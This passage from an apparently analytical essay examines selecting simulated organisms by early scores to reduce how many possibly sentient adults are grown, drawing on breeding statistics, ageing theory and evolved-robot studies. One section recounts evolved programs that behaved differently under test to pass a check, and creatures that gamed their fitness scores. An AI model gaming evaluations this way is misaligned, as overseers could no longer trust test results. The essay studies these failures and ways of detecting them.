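Here h_E and h_M are the square roots of the heritabilities of the early score and of mature fitness. The genetic correlation, r_G, measures how closely inherited differences in one trait go with those in the other. When selection on one trait changes another, breeders call the change a correlated response, and it can be unwelcome. In dairy cattle, the genetic correlation between milk yield and fat percentage is about −0.3, so breeding only for more milk tends to lower the fat percentage.

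Selecting on the adults' own test results would give a gain of i × h_M² × σ, which is not always much larger than the gain from selecting on the early score. Suppose luck affects the adult test so much that the heritability of mature fitness is only 0.25, while the early score has a heritability of 0.81 and the genetic correlation between the two is 0.5. If the program keeps the best 1 per cent, selecting on the early score improves the offspring by 2.67 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60 SD. Growing every candidate and selecting on the adult test gives 2.67 × 0.25 = 0.67 SD. Early selection achieves 90 per cent of that gain without growing the other 99 per cent of the batch. If the adult test were as reliable as the early score, early selection would achieve only half the gain from adult selection.

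An early score can predict the adult trait well even when the genetic correlation between them is low. For example, the early warning signs that Plantec and colleagues found distinguished copies of a single genome. Selecting on a score based on those signs would help the experimenter avoid some bad adults, but it would not improve the next generation, because the copies are genetically identical.

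### Growing 100 adults from 10,000 genomes

Someone who wants a single excellent organism cares more about the best survivor than the average one. Suppose the program scores 10,000 genomes, grows the 100 with the highest scores, and keeps the best adult. *Distribution of the Maximum of Concomitants of Selected Order Statistics* (Nagaraja and David, 1994) derives the distribution of the best adult's trait value, including for normally distributed traits. An approximation is accurate enough for correlations up to about 0.5.

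The 100 survivors average 2.67r SD above the batch in mature fitness. They vary slightly less than the whole batch does, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.90r²), because they all have similar early scores. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives

expected best ≈ 2.67r + 2.51 × √(1 − 0.90r²)

At r = 0.5 this is 1.33 + 2.51 × 0.88 = 3.54. The table shows the results for other correlations, with an exact value in the last row.

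| Predictive correlation | Expected best adult (SD above average) | Adults needed for the same result if chosen at random | Chance that the best of all 10,000 is among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 2.6 | 150 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 450 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 900 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3,000 | 32% |
| 1 | 3.85 | 10,000 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.5 would usually count as mediocre, and selecting on an early score with that correlation loses the best candidate two times in three. But the best remaining adult is nearly as good, and the experimenter has grown 9,900 fewer organisms. At a correlation of 0.05, the early score is almost useless. Researchers have measured these correlations in simulated robots and in living organisms, and their measurements determine which row is realistic.

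Fitness in simulations often doesn't follow a bell curve, which is a convenient assumption. For example, about one in 65 of Medvid and colleagues' random genomes produced a nearly perfect pole balancer. Growing 100 adults at random from such a population gives a 79 per cent chance of including a nearly perfect one, so an early score would add little. An early score helps more on hard tasks, where good candidates are too rare to find by growing a few at random.

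### Choosing how many to grow

Joshi and Nagaraja (1995), in *Joint distribution of maxima of concomitants of subsets of order statistics*, show how to choose the number of survivors so that their best comes close to the best of the whole batch. If sentience is a realistic possibility, each extra survivor is another life at stake. These are the expected best adults from 10,000 genomes when the experimenter grows different numbers of them:

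| Adults grown | Chosen at random | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 300 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.85 |

If the early score has a correlation of 0.5 with the adult result, ten adults selected on that score outperform a hundred chosen at random. Growing 1,000 adults instead of 100 adds 900 lives but raises the expected best by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. An experimenter who wants a 90 per cent chance of keeping the very best candidate must grow about 2,100 at a correlation of 0.5, and about 6,900 at 0.2. Accepting a candidate that is almost as good means growing far fewer organisms.

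Scoring more genomes is also better than growing more adults. If the program scores 100,000 genomes and still grows only 100, the expected best at r = 0.5 rises to 3.9, the same as from growing all 10,000 candidates in the original batch. This calculation assumes that the correlation holds among the very highest scores, but those candidates may have some peculiarity that happens to raise their score.

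### Screening in several stages

The gains from successive filters add up. The gain at each stage is intensity times correlation times standard deviation, but the program has to recalculate the correlation and standard deviation among the remaining candidates, because earlier filters have made those candidates more alike.

Suppose a genome score has a correlation of 0.2 with mature fitness, an embryo score has a correlation of 0.5 with it, and the genome score predicts fitness only through its correlation of 0.4 with the embryo score. The program scores 10,000 genomes, grows the best 1,000 into embryos, and then grows the best 100 embryos to maturity. The first filter raises average fitness by 0.35 SD. Among the survivors, the embryo score's correlation with fitness is only 0.47, and the second filter adds 0.82 SD, for a total gain of 1.17 SD. Growing all 10,000 genomes into embryos and picking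 the best 100 by embryo score would have gained 1.33 SD, while picking the best 100 by genome score alone would have gained 0.53 SD.

The experimenter keeps 88 per cent of the gain while growing a tenth of the embryos, but grows 100 adults in each case. Screening in stages therefore mainly saves computing, which is useful if a good embryo score takes a lot of it. It spares sentient lives only if the saved computing lets the experimenter use a better score before the cut-off and then grow fewer adults.

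*A Strategy To Exploit Surrogate Sire Technology in Livestock Breeding Programs* (2018) reports that most plant breeding programmes first test many individuals imprecisely, then fewer of them more precisely. In the paper's livestock simulations, with 14,000 offspring available for testing, the best plan was to test 112 candidate fathers with about 125 offspring each. This plan was best whether or not the preceding genetic test was accurate, although a more accurate test gave more progress.

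How many organisms an early test should discard depends on its accuracy. *Modeling of genetic gain for single traits from marker-assisted seedling selection* (2016) compared DNA tests on seedlings with later tests on the plants. When the DNA test was at least as accurate a guide to a plant's genetic worth, progress was greatest if breeders used it for as much of the selection as possible. When it was less accurate, they did better to discard only the seedlings with the least desirable genotypes and leave the rest of the selection to the later test. Early tests on simulated organisms would often be the less accurate ones too, but an experimenter would have to ignore this advice, because early evaluation is meant to avoid later tests on a large number of survivors.

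### Traits that appear only after the test

Selection on an early score can leave later traits to decay. Evolutionary biologists met the same problem when they tried to explain why animals age. In 1966 William Hamilton calculated how much a change in survival at each age matters to natural selection. Rose, Rauser and colleagues (2007), in *Hamilton's Forces of Natural Selection After Forty Years*, give his scaling function, written here with g for the growth rate of the population:

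s(x) = sum, over all ages y later than x, of e^(−gy) × l(y) × m(y)

Here l(y) is the chance of surviving to age y, and m(y) is the number of offspring at that age. The first factor makes late offspring count for less in a growing population. *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing* (2021) explains that this is because they form a smaller share of that population.

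Suppose the population is not growing and an animal has on average 0.5 offspring at age one, 0.3 at two and 0.2 at three, after allowing for the chance of dying first. Before age one, s is 1, because dying then loses all the offspring. It falls to 0.5 after the first breeding season, 0.2 after the second and zero after the third. A mutation that kills the animal at age four therefore doesn't reduce its number of offspring. *Senescence*, a 2021 review, describes Peter Medawar's prediction of a "selection shadow" at late ages, where harmful mutations can accumulate because selection barely opposes them. Medawar had this idea before Hamilton put it into equations.

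Rose and colleagues report a direct test on ten populations of fruit flies descended from one ancestral stock. For more than 100 generations, experimenters bred five of the populations from flies 14 days old and five from flies 70 days old. Death rates rose with age much more slowly in the late-breeding flies. The average lifespan was 60 to 80 days in the late-breeding populations and about 25 to 45 in the others, according to Phelan, Archer and colleagues (2003) in *Breakdown in Correlations During Laboratory Evolution. I. Comparative Analyses of Drosophila Populations*. Evidence from the wild is less consistent. In one study, guppies from places with high early mortality did not age sooner, contrary to expectation.

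If a program bred directly from the best embryos and never tested adults, the selection shadow would begin at the early test. A mutation that ruined the adult brain would spread as easily as one that had no effect, as long as it didn't change the embryo's score.

Some harmful mutations would do better than that. Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, argued that selection can actively favour a gene that helps early and harms later, which biologists now call antagonistic pleiotropy. His invented example is a mutation that hardens growing bones and later hardens the arteries too. He wrote a gene's overall effect as

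W = (1 + m₁p₁) × (1 + m₂p₂) × …

Each m is the size of one effect on fitness, and p is the proportion of the organism's expected reproduction that the effect can influence. A gene spreads if W is greater than 1. Suppose a mutation improves an early trait by 2 per cent, with p = 1, and damages a late one by 30 per cent, with p = 0.05. Then W = 1.02 × 0.985 ≈ 1.005, and the gene spreads despite the damage. If reproduction depends only on an embryo's score, p is zero for everything that happens later, so damage to the adult does not lower W, however severe it is.

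The proposal avoids the extreme case because the adults' results determine which survivors become parents. But selection on the early score may still have the stronger effect. In the run with 1,000 genomes per generation, the program grows the 20 with the best early scores, a selection intensity of 2.42. Suppose it then breeds from the best five of those 20 adults, an intensity of about 1.21. If the correlation between early score and mature fitness were −0.45, the two steps would roughly cancel out, and the parents would be about as fit as the average candidate. If the correlation were more negative, the adults would get worse over the generations even though the program bred from the best it had grown.

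### Why the correlation itself changes

Selection also changes the correlation it depends on, partly because parents chosen for high early scores resemble each other in the genes behind those scores, so their offspring differ less in those genes. In *Changes in genetic correlations by index selection*, Itoh derived the size of this effect for traits that depend on many genes. When breeders select on one trait, its genetic correlation with another moves towards zero but never changes sign. If heritability is 0.5 and breeders use a tenth of the males and half of the females as parents, a genetic correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.46 in one generation.

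The drop is larger if breeders select on both traits. If the traits have equal weights and their ordinary correlation is also 0.5, the same genetic correlation falls to about 0.42. Selecting on both traits is closer to the proposal, which selects on early scores and then on adult results. Both drops are temporary, and half of each disappears in the next generation if selection stops. Itoh's formulas describe sexual populations, so they apply best to programs that splice genomes together.

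Long experiments on flies have found larger changes. Phelan and colleagues compared 75 populations under 15 breeding regimes. In some populations, experimenters starved the flies until 80 per cent had died and bred from the rest. The average time to starvation rose from 65 hours to more than nine days. The relationship between stress resistance and longevity broke down in the populations with extreme resistance. Resistance had seemed a good stand-in for longevity because selecting for either one had improved the other. Neither inbreeding nor the conditions in which the team measured lifespan explained the breakdown.

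The companion study, *Breakdown in Correlations During Laboratory Evolution. II. Selection on Stress Resistance* (Archer, Phelan and colleagues, 2003), found that flies selected for starvation resistance at first lived longer too. Their lifespans then began to shorten, even as their resistance kept rising. A breeder who measured the correlation only at the start would not have known that continued selection was shortening the flies' lives.

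A likely explanation is that the first mutations to spread are those that make a fly healthier in general. Once they are common, further progress has to come from mutations that help with starvation in particular, and some of these harm other traits. Selecting simulated organisms on an early score could have the same effect. At first, well-connected sensors in an embryo might be a sign of good growth rules, but after 100 generations the rules might produce well-connected sensors and little else.

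In *The devil in the details of life-history evolution*, Chippindale, Ngo and Rose (2003) tested selection on the speed of development, which is closer to an early score. In ten of their 55 fly populations, only the first 15 to 20 per cent of adults to emerge were allowed to breed. After 100 generations the life cycle took eight days, but the larvae grew more slowly and fewer survived to adulthood. An earlier trade-off between growth rate and survival appeared only where selection on young flies was weak. Chippindale and colleagues doubt that stable trade-offs of this kind exist.

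In flies, the well-known correlation between high late fertility and low early fertility depended on how it was tested. At first, flies bred for late fertility laid fewer eggs when young than the short-lived flies they were compared with. After about 20 generations, the standard test no longer showed this difference, and later the late breeders laid more eggs even when young. But they still laid fewer when researchers matched the conditions in which the short-lived flies had evolved. A correlation measured in one simulated world may therefore not hold in another.

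Strong selection seems to do the most damage, which is a problem because early evaluation has to discard most candidates. As a compromise, the program could reject the worse half of the 10,000 embryos and then pick 100 of the others at random. The number of adults stays at 100, but the selection intensity falls from 2.67 to 0.80, so the population should adapt to the score more slowly. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected value of the best adult falls from 3.5 to 2.7, which is hard to justify unless the correlation would otherwise collapse.

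### Organisms that behaved differently in the test

A population can adapt to a test in stranger ways. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 stories of digital evolution surprising the people who ran it. In one, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Falling gave them a high average speed over ten seconds but would have been no use in a longer test.

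The most relevant story comes from Avida, a system whose organisms are small programs that copy themselves. Its co-creator Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without the complication of mutations that speed up copying. He therefore had the system pause whenever a mutation occurred, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent.

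Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise, which should have been impossible. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs but to copy quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose because organisms evolved to perform only sometimes the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the real environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the real environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

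Although Ofria's test rejected organisms for performing too well and an early score rejects them for performing too poorly, in both cases a genome gains by producing one result in the test and another outside it. An embryo may be able to do this more easily. Ofria's organisms had to evolve a response to particular inputs, but growth rules can have different effects at different ages. Some encodings, such as Fehrman and colleagues', also supply the organism's age as an input.

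Randomising the test would help a little here too. The program could score each embryo at a random step before the cut-off, so that no mutation could improve the embryo only at the step being scored. But the adult would still be untested, because every possible step comes before the cut-off. Ofria's final remedy worked because it measured organisms in the environment where they lived. The equivalent for early evaluation is to grow some of the embryos to adulthood and test them then.

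The same selection pressure could favour genomes that evade the safeguard, even if nobody intends it. If the program stops a candidate as soon as its network contains a forbidden structure, genomes that build an equivalent structure the check doesn't recognise have longer to grow and may score better. An experimenter would be wise to run a second check that never affects which candidates reproduce, and to look for cases where the two checks disagree.

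### How many adults an audit needs

A small full-life audit says very little about the predictive correlation. If the true correlation is 0.3 and the sample's correlation happens to be exactly that, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are as follows:

| Adults in the audit | Range of plausible correlations |
|---|---|
| 30 | −0.07 to 0.60 |
| 85 | 0.09 to 0.48 |
| 400 | 0.21 to 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 to 0.36 |

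An audit of about 85 adults has an 80 per cent chance of showing that a correlation of 0.3 is not zero. That is probably the smallest useful audit, and its estimate is still imprecise. If it measured a correlation of 0.3, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.48. In the example with 10,000 genomes, those two correlations would give expected best adults of 2.7 and 3.5. Detecting a drop in the correlation from 0.3 to zero between two audits takes about 167 adults in each.

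The sample has to cover the full range of early scores, not just the top 1 per cent, who will grow to adulthood anyway. Scores within that group are so similar that a correlation of 0.3 in the whole batch shrinks to about 0.1, and detecting a correlation that small would take more than 800 adults.

With 15 adults from the top tenth of early scores and 15 from the bottom tenth, the experimenter has about the same chance of detecting the correlation as with 85 chosen at random. The top 15 can come from the adults that the search grows anyway, so the audit adds only 15 lives. But the experimenter learns nothing about the candidates in between, where the early score may be failing.

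In the run with 1,000 genomes and 200 generations, growing ten random rejects per generation accounts for 2,000 of the 6,000 adults. Collecting 85 rejects takes nearly nine generations, and collecting 167 takes about 17, by which time the correlation may have changed again. Auditing 85 rejects once every 20 generations would add only 850 adults over the run and give a more precise estimate each time, but the search could then follow a misleading score for 20 generations before anyone noticed. Sampling every generation seems worth the extra adults early in a run, when nobody yet knows how fast the population adapts.

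Skipping the audit can also waste lives. At a correlation of 0.3, 100 selected adults are as useful as 900 random ones. If the correlation has fallen to zero, the experimenter still grows 100 adults per generation, though they are no more useful than 100 random ones.

An experimenter can correct a bad score after an audit exposes it, but the corrected score can also fail. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them instead by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, and some scores improved almost tenfold. The creatures had become long poles with heavy heads, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air. Krcah discovered this by watching them, because the scores alone looked like a great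 success.

An audit can also miss a rare kind of organism that the early score always rejects. If one in 200 rejects would have developed slowly into an excellent adult, a random audit of 85 rejects has about a 65 per cent chance of including none of them.

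## Early and mature performance in simulated robots

Simulated robots make it easy to measure how well early performance predicts mature performance, because researchers can score the same body after a little training and again after a lot. In most of these experiments, the body evolves and a controller (usually a small neural network) learns to move it. "Early" therefore means early in learning, when the body is complete and the controller is already running. An embryo gives an experimenter less information, so if a robot's first attempts at walking poorly predict how well it will eventually walk, an embryo's shape will probably be an even worse predictor.

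### Good bodies with unsuitable controllers

When a mutation changes a robot's body, the offspring often inherits a controller that suited its parent. *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (Cheney, Bongard and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot born with longer legs. It could take longer strides, but its controller still applies the force that suited short legs, so it walks badly, and an algorithm that scores it immediately will discard it.

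To find out how much such mistakes matter, the team evolved soft robots built from up to 125 voxels, which are small cubes of simulated muscle or passive tissue. In some trials, they protected new bodies by tracking how many generations had passed since each robot's body last changed, and removing a robot only if another scored better without having had more time to adapt. They ran 30 trials of 5,000 generations under each selection rule.

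| Selection rule | Average distance covered by the best robot (voxels) |
|---|---|
| Immediate score only | 21.7 |
| Protection for robots with a new controller | 22.0 |
| Protection for robots with a new body | 32.0 |

Greater variety in the population is unlikely to explain the improvement, because any form of protection helps maintain variety, yet protecting new controllers hardly helped (middle row). When new bodies were protected, offspring that started out worse than their parents later overtook them about 77 times per run. Under immediate scoring this happened only 1.4 times per run, because most such offspring were eliminated before they could improve.

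Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, studied the same problem in Evolution Gym, a simulator of two-dimensional soft robots. They limited the bodies to a grid of three by three voxels, which let them evolve a controller for each of the 1,305,840 usable bodies and so estimate how well each could perform. They then compared these estimates with the results of three evolutionary algorithms that changed bodies and controllers together, each run 100 times.

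Most runs failed to find any of the 308 best bodies. The three algorithms succeeded 22, 17 and 13 times, and many runs got stuck on a body one voxel away from a better one. Misleading early scores made the search hard. When the team gave an algorithm each body's estimated potential instead of its current score, it consistently found excellent bodies with half the population and a tenth of the generations. Mertan and Cheney had seen the same pattern in *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024), where joint evolution missed good bodies that a search over bodies alone found easily.

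The algorithm that protects new bodies succeeded only 13 times, although it also found the best robot. This is weaker support for protection than the 2017 results, but the comparison was harder. The two rival algorithms had their own ways of keeping the population varied, and in such small robots every one-voxel change counted as a new body. The evidence that selecting on immediate scores rejects good bodies is stronger than the evidence that protecting new bodies helps.

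Protection would not suit early evaluation, because it gives doubtful candidates more time. Another remedy is to have each body learn with a fresh controller, so that no robot starts with one adapted to a different body, but some bodies then learn faster than others.

### Learning speed and performance ceiling

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how the length of training affects which bodies evolve in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*. They also used Evolution Gym, with a five-by-five grid that allows more than 10^17 bodies. The robots had to carry a box, push a box or cross a soft bridge. Their controllers trained for 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 iterations, each a round of practice followed by an adjustment to the network. The team did five runs for each task and training length, and each run evaluated 1,000 robots. They then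 retrained the robots from the shorter runs for the full 3,000 iterations to see what they could have achieved.

They described each robot's learning curve with two numbers:

score after C iterations = A × tanh(α × C / 3,000) + noise

The function tanh rises steeply from 0 and levels off at 1. A is therefore the robot's performance ceiling, which Song and colleagues call its true potential, and α is its learning speed. Here are two invented robots:

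| Iterations | Fast learner (A = 6, α = 3) | Slow learner (A = 10, α = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| 3,000 | 6.0 | 8.3 |

A program that stops training at 1,000 iterations, a common choice in this field, can keep a robot that performs better early and discard one that would have performed better with more training. One such pair appeared in the box-carrying task.

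Across whole populations, scores after 1,000 or fewer training iterations were significantly below what the robots could eventually reach, but scores after 2,000 were not. Robots that survived selection after short training also ranked lower when the team re-sorted them by full-length results. Average learning speed rose over the generations with 200 iterations but stayed level with 3,000. Short training had selected for fast learners, a bias that GESP and successive halving are also prone to.

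The bias was small compared with the differences between individual robots. In the carrying task, robots from the 500-iteration runs needed 1,995 iterations on average to get close to their peak, and robots from the 3,000-iteration runs needed 2,201. Within each group, the standard deviation was about 700 to 800.

### AdaControl

Training every robot for 3,000 iterations avoids the bias but takes a lot of computing. Song and colleagues propose a method called AdaControl, which trains for longer only when fast learners seem to have an unfair advantage. Each generation goes through these steps:

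1. The program trains every controller for 500 iterations.
2. It ranks the robots and provisionally chooses the survivors.
3. It fits the formula to each robot's learning curve so far, then divides the survivors' average learning speed by that of the whole population.
4. If the ratio is above 1.1, it trains every controller for another 100 iterations and returns to step 2, up to a limit of 2,000 iterations.
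5. Otherwise, the survivors reproduce.

If the survivors' average speed is 1.5 and the population's is 1.2, for example, the ratio is 1.25 and training continues.

AdaControl used an average of 1,064 iterations per robot for carrying, 610 for pushing and 584 for the bridge. That is 65 to 81 per cent fewer than full training, and the best robots were about as good. On the two box tasks, the high-scoring robots were also more varied. Compared with a fixed 2,000 iterations, which the team's own results suggest would have removed most of the bias, the reduction is 47 to 71 per cent.

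AdaControl would achieve little by itself as a safeguard against suffering, because every robot still gets a working controller and at least 500 iterations of experience. The check in step 3 is more useful. A program that scores embryos could compare the chosen ones with the whole batch on a trait that shouldn't matter, such as growth rate. If the chosen embryos grew much faster, the score would probably be favouring early developers. AdaControl responds by lengthening the evaluation, but that might take the embryos past the cut-off. The program could instead compare embryos when they have the same number of cells, whatever their age.

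### Range restriction

Song and colleagues also compared learning speed with performance ceiling in 250 robots from the carrying task and found almost no relationship (rank correlation 0.05, p = 0.23). This result does not show that early scores are useless for predicting mature performance.

An early score depends on a robot's ceiling as well as its learning speed, because near the start of training the formula gives a score of roughly A × α × C / 3,000. If speed and ceiling are unrelated but vary by the same proportion, the early score has a correlation of 0.71 with the ceiling on a logarithmic scale. If speed varies twice as much as the ceiling, the correlation is still 0.45.

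The 250 robots were also the top 5 per cent by final performance. Correlations usually shrink within such a group, as they do in an audit limited to the top early scores. Statisticians call this range restriction. Take eight robots:

| Robot | Rank after full training | Rank after short training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 6 |
| F | 6 | 8 |
| G | 7 | 5 |
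| H | 8 | 7 |

Across all eight, the rank correlation is 0.76, and the early test separates the better half from the worse half perfectly. Among A, B, C and D alone, the correlation is exactly zero. With bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.5 across all candidates falls to about 0.21 among the top 5 per cent by mature fitness. Looking only at the champions would therefore underestimate how well the early score predicts mature fitness across all candidates.

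In their survey of 1.3 million bodies, Mertan and Cheney compared the ranking of bodies at each stage of controller evolution with the final ranking. Among the top few per cent of bodies, the correlation stayed near zero for the early generations. The correlation across all bodies had no such flat period, probably in large part because many bodies can barely move and even a short test can identify them.

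This affects the gains calculated in the previous section, which assumed that the early score is equally informative at every level of quality. If the score mainly identifies failures, it can still spare a great many organisms from growing up, but it will be worse at finding the best candidate than the overall correlation suggests. Rejecting the clear failures and choosing at random among the rest would then lose less than it seemed to.

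### Two explanations for faster learning

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested in 1896 that evolution can gradually turn learned behaviour into instinct. Learning takes time and energy, so animals that need less of it tend to leave more offspring. After many generations, animals may quickly learn a skill that their ancestors learned slowly, or even be born with it, although no animal passes on what it has learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

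*Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) reported the first demonstration in evolving bodies that selection for final performance can also speed up learning. Each run trained about 4,000 jointed robots, with up to ten limbs each, over roughly ten generations. Every robot learned from scratch for 5 million steps, and selection was based only on its performance at the end. Even so, the time that the best robots needed to reach a fixed score halved within ten generations.

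Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the physics of the robots' bodies. Robots that used less energy learned faster and performed better in the end, so selecting for final performance also selected for faster learning. If they are right, early and mature performance partly share a cause, which would support early scoring.

Song and colleagues think the effect is an artifact of short training. They point out that the learning curves in the 2021 study were still rising when training stopped, so the "final" score was an early one and was higher for robots that learned faster. In their own runs, learning speed rose under short training and stayed level under full training, which fits this explanation. But they worked with soft, flat robots and did not retrain the jointed ones.

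The two teams also measured speed differently. Gupta and colleagues timed how long robots took to reach a fixed score, and a robot with a higher ceiling reaches that score sooner even if its α is no larger. Under Song and colleagues' formula, raising the ceiling from 6 to 12 with α unchanged more than halves the time needed to score 3. Some of the reported speed-up could therefore come from higher ceilings rather than faster learning. Song and colleagues also found that fast learners used less energy, so the physical explanation may be partly right. Training the 2021 robots until their curves levelled off would do much to settle the question.

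### Testing at birth or after a period of learning

Luo, Stuurman and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*, compared two ways of judging newborn robots. One version of their program scored each robot at birth, using the controller it had inherited. The other gave each robot an "infancy" of 100 learning trials before scoring it or letting it reproduce.

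The timing of the test changed which bodies evolved. The best robots tested at birth consisted almost entirely of hinges, while the best tested after infancy had more limbs and were highly symmetrical. An early test can therefore push evolution towards organisms that work without practice. The benefit of learning also grew over the generations, similar to what Gupta and colleagues reported.

The later test needed far fewer robots. In one pair of runs with 30,000 tests each, the program that judged robots at birth went through about 10,000 of them, and the best scored 1.92. The program that judged them later had tested only its first 100 robots, and the best scored 31.9. If the robots were sentient, testing at birth would mean 10,000 very short lives instead of 100 longer ones. It would be the worse choice for anyone who wanted a good robot and few minds. Early evaluation avoids this problem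 only if the test comes before the robots can become sentient.

Selection on immature bodies can also improve adult performance. Benureau and Tani (2022), in *Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale*, evolved ways of walking for a soft, starfish-like robot with six tentacles. In the first generation, every robot was half the adult size, with weaker muscles. The bodies grew slightly with each generation, reached adult size at generation 2,000 and stayed there for another 2,000. Over 100 runs, the resulting adults moved significantly farther than those from searches that used adult bodies throughout. Benureau and Tani think the changing bodies stopped the search from settling on a mediocre gait too soon.

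This result is encouraging, with two qualifications. No robot grew during its own life, so the experiment did not test whether a particular juvenile becomes a good adult. Selection also acted on adults for the whole second half of the search, which left plenty of time to correct mistakes.

### Unstable measures of mature fitness

An early score can't predict mature fitness well if mature fitness is poorly defined. In *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026) trained controllers for 100 bodies evolved with Gupta and colleagues' method and varied one detail of the training. In one version, an attempt ended when the robot's torso sank below half its starting height. In another, the robot could continue after a fall. The two versions' rankings of the bodies had a correlation of only 0.21, whereas random variation between training runs alone would have left it at about 0.89.

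An early score that perfectly predicted one of these rankings would predict the other poorly. So the experimenter has to decide how the adults will live and learn before fitting an early score, and refit the score if those conditions change.

The same body can also have different mature scores depending on how its controller evolved. Mertan and Cheney took the five best bodies from their survey and evolved new controllers for them from scratch. For two of the five, a new controller was very unlikely to match the one that had evolved along with a series of earlier bodies.

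### Scoring a body without a brain

All the early scores so far come from robots with working controllers. Two recent studies come closer to what early evaluation requires, because they move each body with a simple rhythm, without any sensing or learning.

Debnath and Choudhury (2026), in *Pāņini*, measured how far 31 legged bodies travelled under one fixed rhythm, then trained a controller for each. The rank correlation between distance under the fixed rhythm and performance after training was 0.355 (p = 0.050). With so few bodies, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.6. An earlier test on 28 bodies found no correlation, but their limbs were mounted incorrectly. Debnath and Choudhury consider the fixed-rhythm score too weak to rank bodies on its own. It might still be useful for screening large batches, where even a weak correlation helps.

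Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Task Reward*, ran a larger test on 874 soft robots from Evolution Gym. A wave of contractions, controlled by four numbers, passed through each body. The program tried 48 random settings for each body and kept the best. This takes at most 24,000 simulated steps, compared with 600,000 for training a controller. The correlation between the best wave's score and the trained robot's score was 0.63 for walking on flat ground, 0.57 for carrying a box and 0.32 for walking down stairs. These correlations are mostly higher than Debnath and Choudhury's, possibly because Zhang chose the best wave for each body, while they used the same rhythm for every body.

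Many of the 874 robots were close relatives, so the figures are less reliable than the sample size suggests. The choice of rhythm also matters. When Zhang timed the contractions by each muscle's number in the program's list instead of its position in the body, the two rankings of the same robots had correlations of only 0.50 to 0.63. Some pairs of robots performed almost equally after training but very differently without a brain. One pair scored 10.58 and 10.60 with trained controllers, but 5.93 and 2.12 with the wave.

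Zhang also tried to predict the wave score from nine features of a body's shape, such as its compactness and the position of its muscles. The predictions were mostly worse than guessing the average for every robot. Zhang did not test whether the same features predict performance after training, so this is only indirect evidence against scoring bodies by their shape, but it suggests that an experimenter may need to set a body in motion to learn much about it.

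A simulation can test an adult body without giving it a mind. Where the genome describes body and brain separately, as in Cheney and colleagues' robots, a program can grow an adult body with no nervous system, move it with a wave, and discard it if it performs badly, so only bodies that pass would need a brain. A body with no sensors and no neural network is very unlikely to be sentient during the test.

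This screening would be most useful for tasks such as walking, where performance depends heavily on the body, and of little help in a search for intelligence, where candidates differ mainly in their brains. None of these studies scored a brain before it was running. The closest evidence is still Plantec and colleagues' early warning signs, which came from copies of a single genome. The correlation between a partly grown network and the adult's performance is largely unmeasured across different genomes.

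## Early and mature performance in living organisms

Tree and cattle breeders have predicted adult performance from early measurements for decades, and they have raised enough of their candidates to know how accurate those predictions were. Ecologists who follow wild animals from birth to death find much weaker relationships, partly because luck has a large effect on an animal's life. Some fertility clinics now offer similar predictions for human embryos.

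### Forest trees

Loblolly pines, an important timber tree in the southern United States, typically grow for about 32 years before foresters fell them. A breeder who waited that long to choose parents would get through one generation in a career. Breeders therefore choose young trees and rely on the juvenile–mature correlation, the correlation between a trait at an early age and the same trait later.

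In 1980 Clem Lambeth found a simple rule for height that fitted data from several conifer species:

correlation = 1.02 + 0.306 × ln(younger age / older age)

The correlation depends only on the ratio of the two ages. Height at 8 should predict height at 16 just as well as height at 16 predicts height at 32, with a correlation of 0.81 in both cases.

The rule describes the measured heights of individual trees, which depend partly on soil and neighbours. Breeders also want the genetic correlation, which covers only inherited differences. Lambeth and Dill (2001), in *Prediction Models for Juvenile-Mature Correlations for Loblolly Pine Growth Traits*, estimated it from 15 trials in North Carolina, with trees measured between the ages of 2 and 20. The genetic correlations were generally higher than the 1980 rule predicts, and a different formula fitted them better:

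genetic correlation = 1.02 − 0.098 × [ln(younger age / older age)]²

The table applies both formulas to a harvest at age 32. The last column compares the genetic gain per year with that of a breeder who waits until then, assuming that each new generation takes another four years to breed and plant.

| Age at selection | 1980 rule | Genetic correlation | Relative gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 1.6 |
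| 4 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 2.7 |
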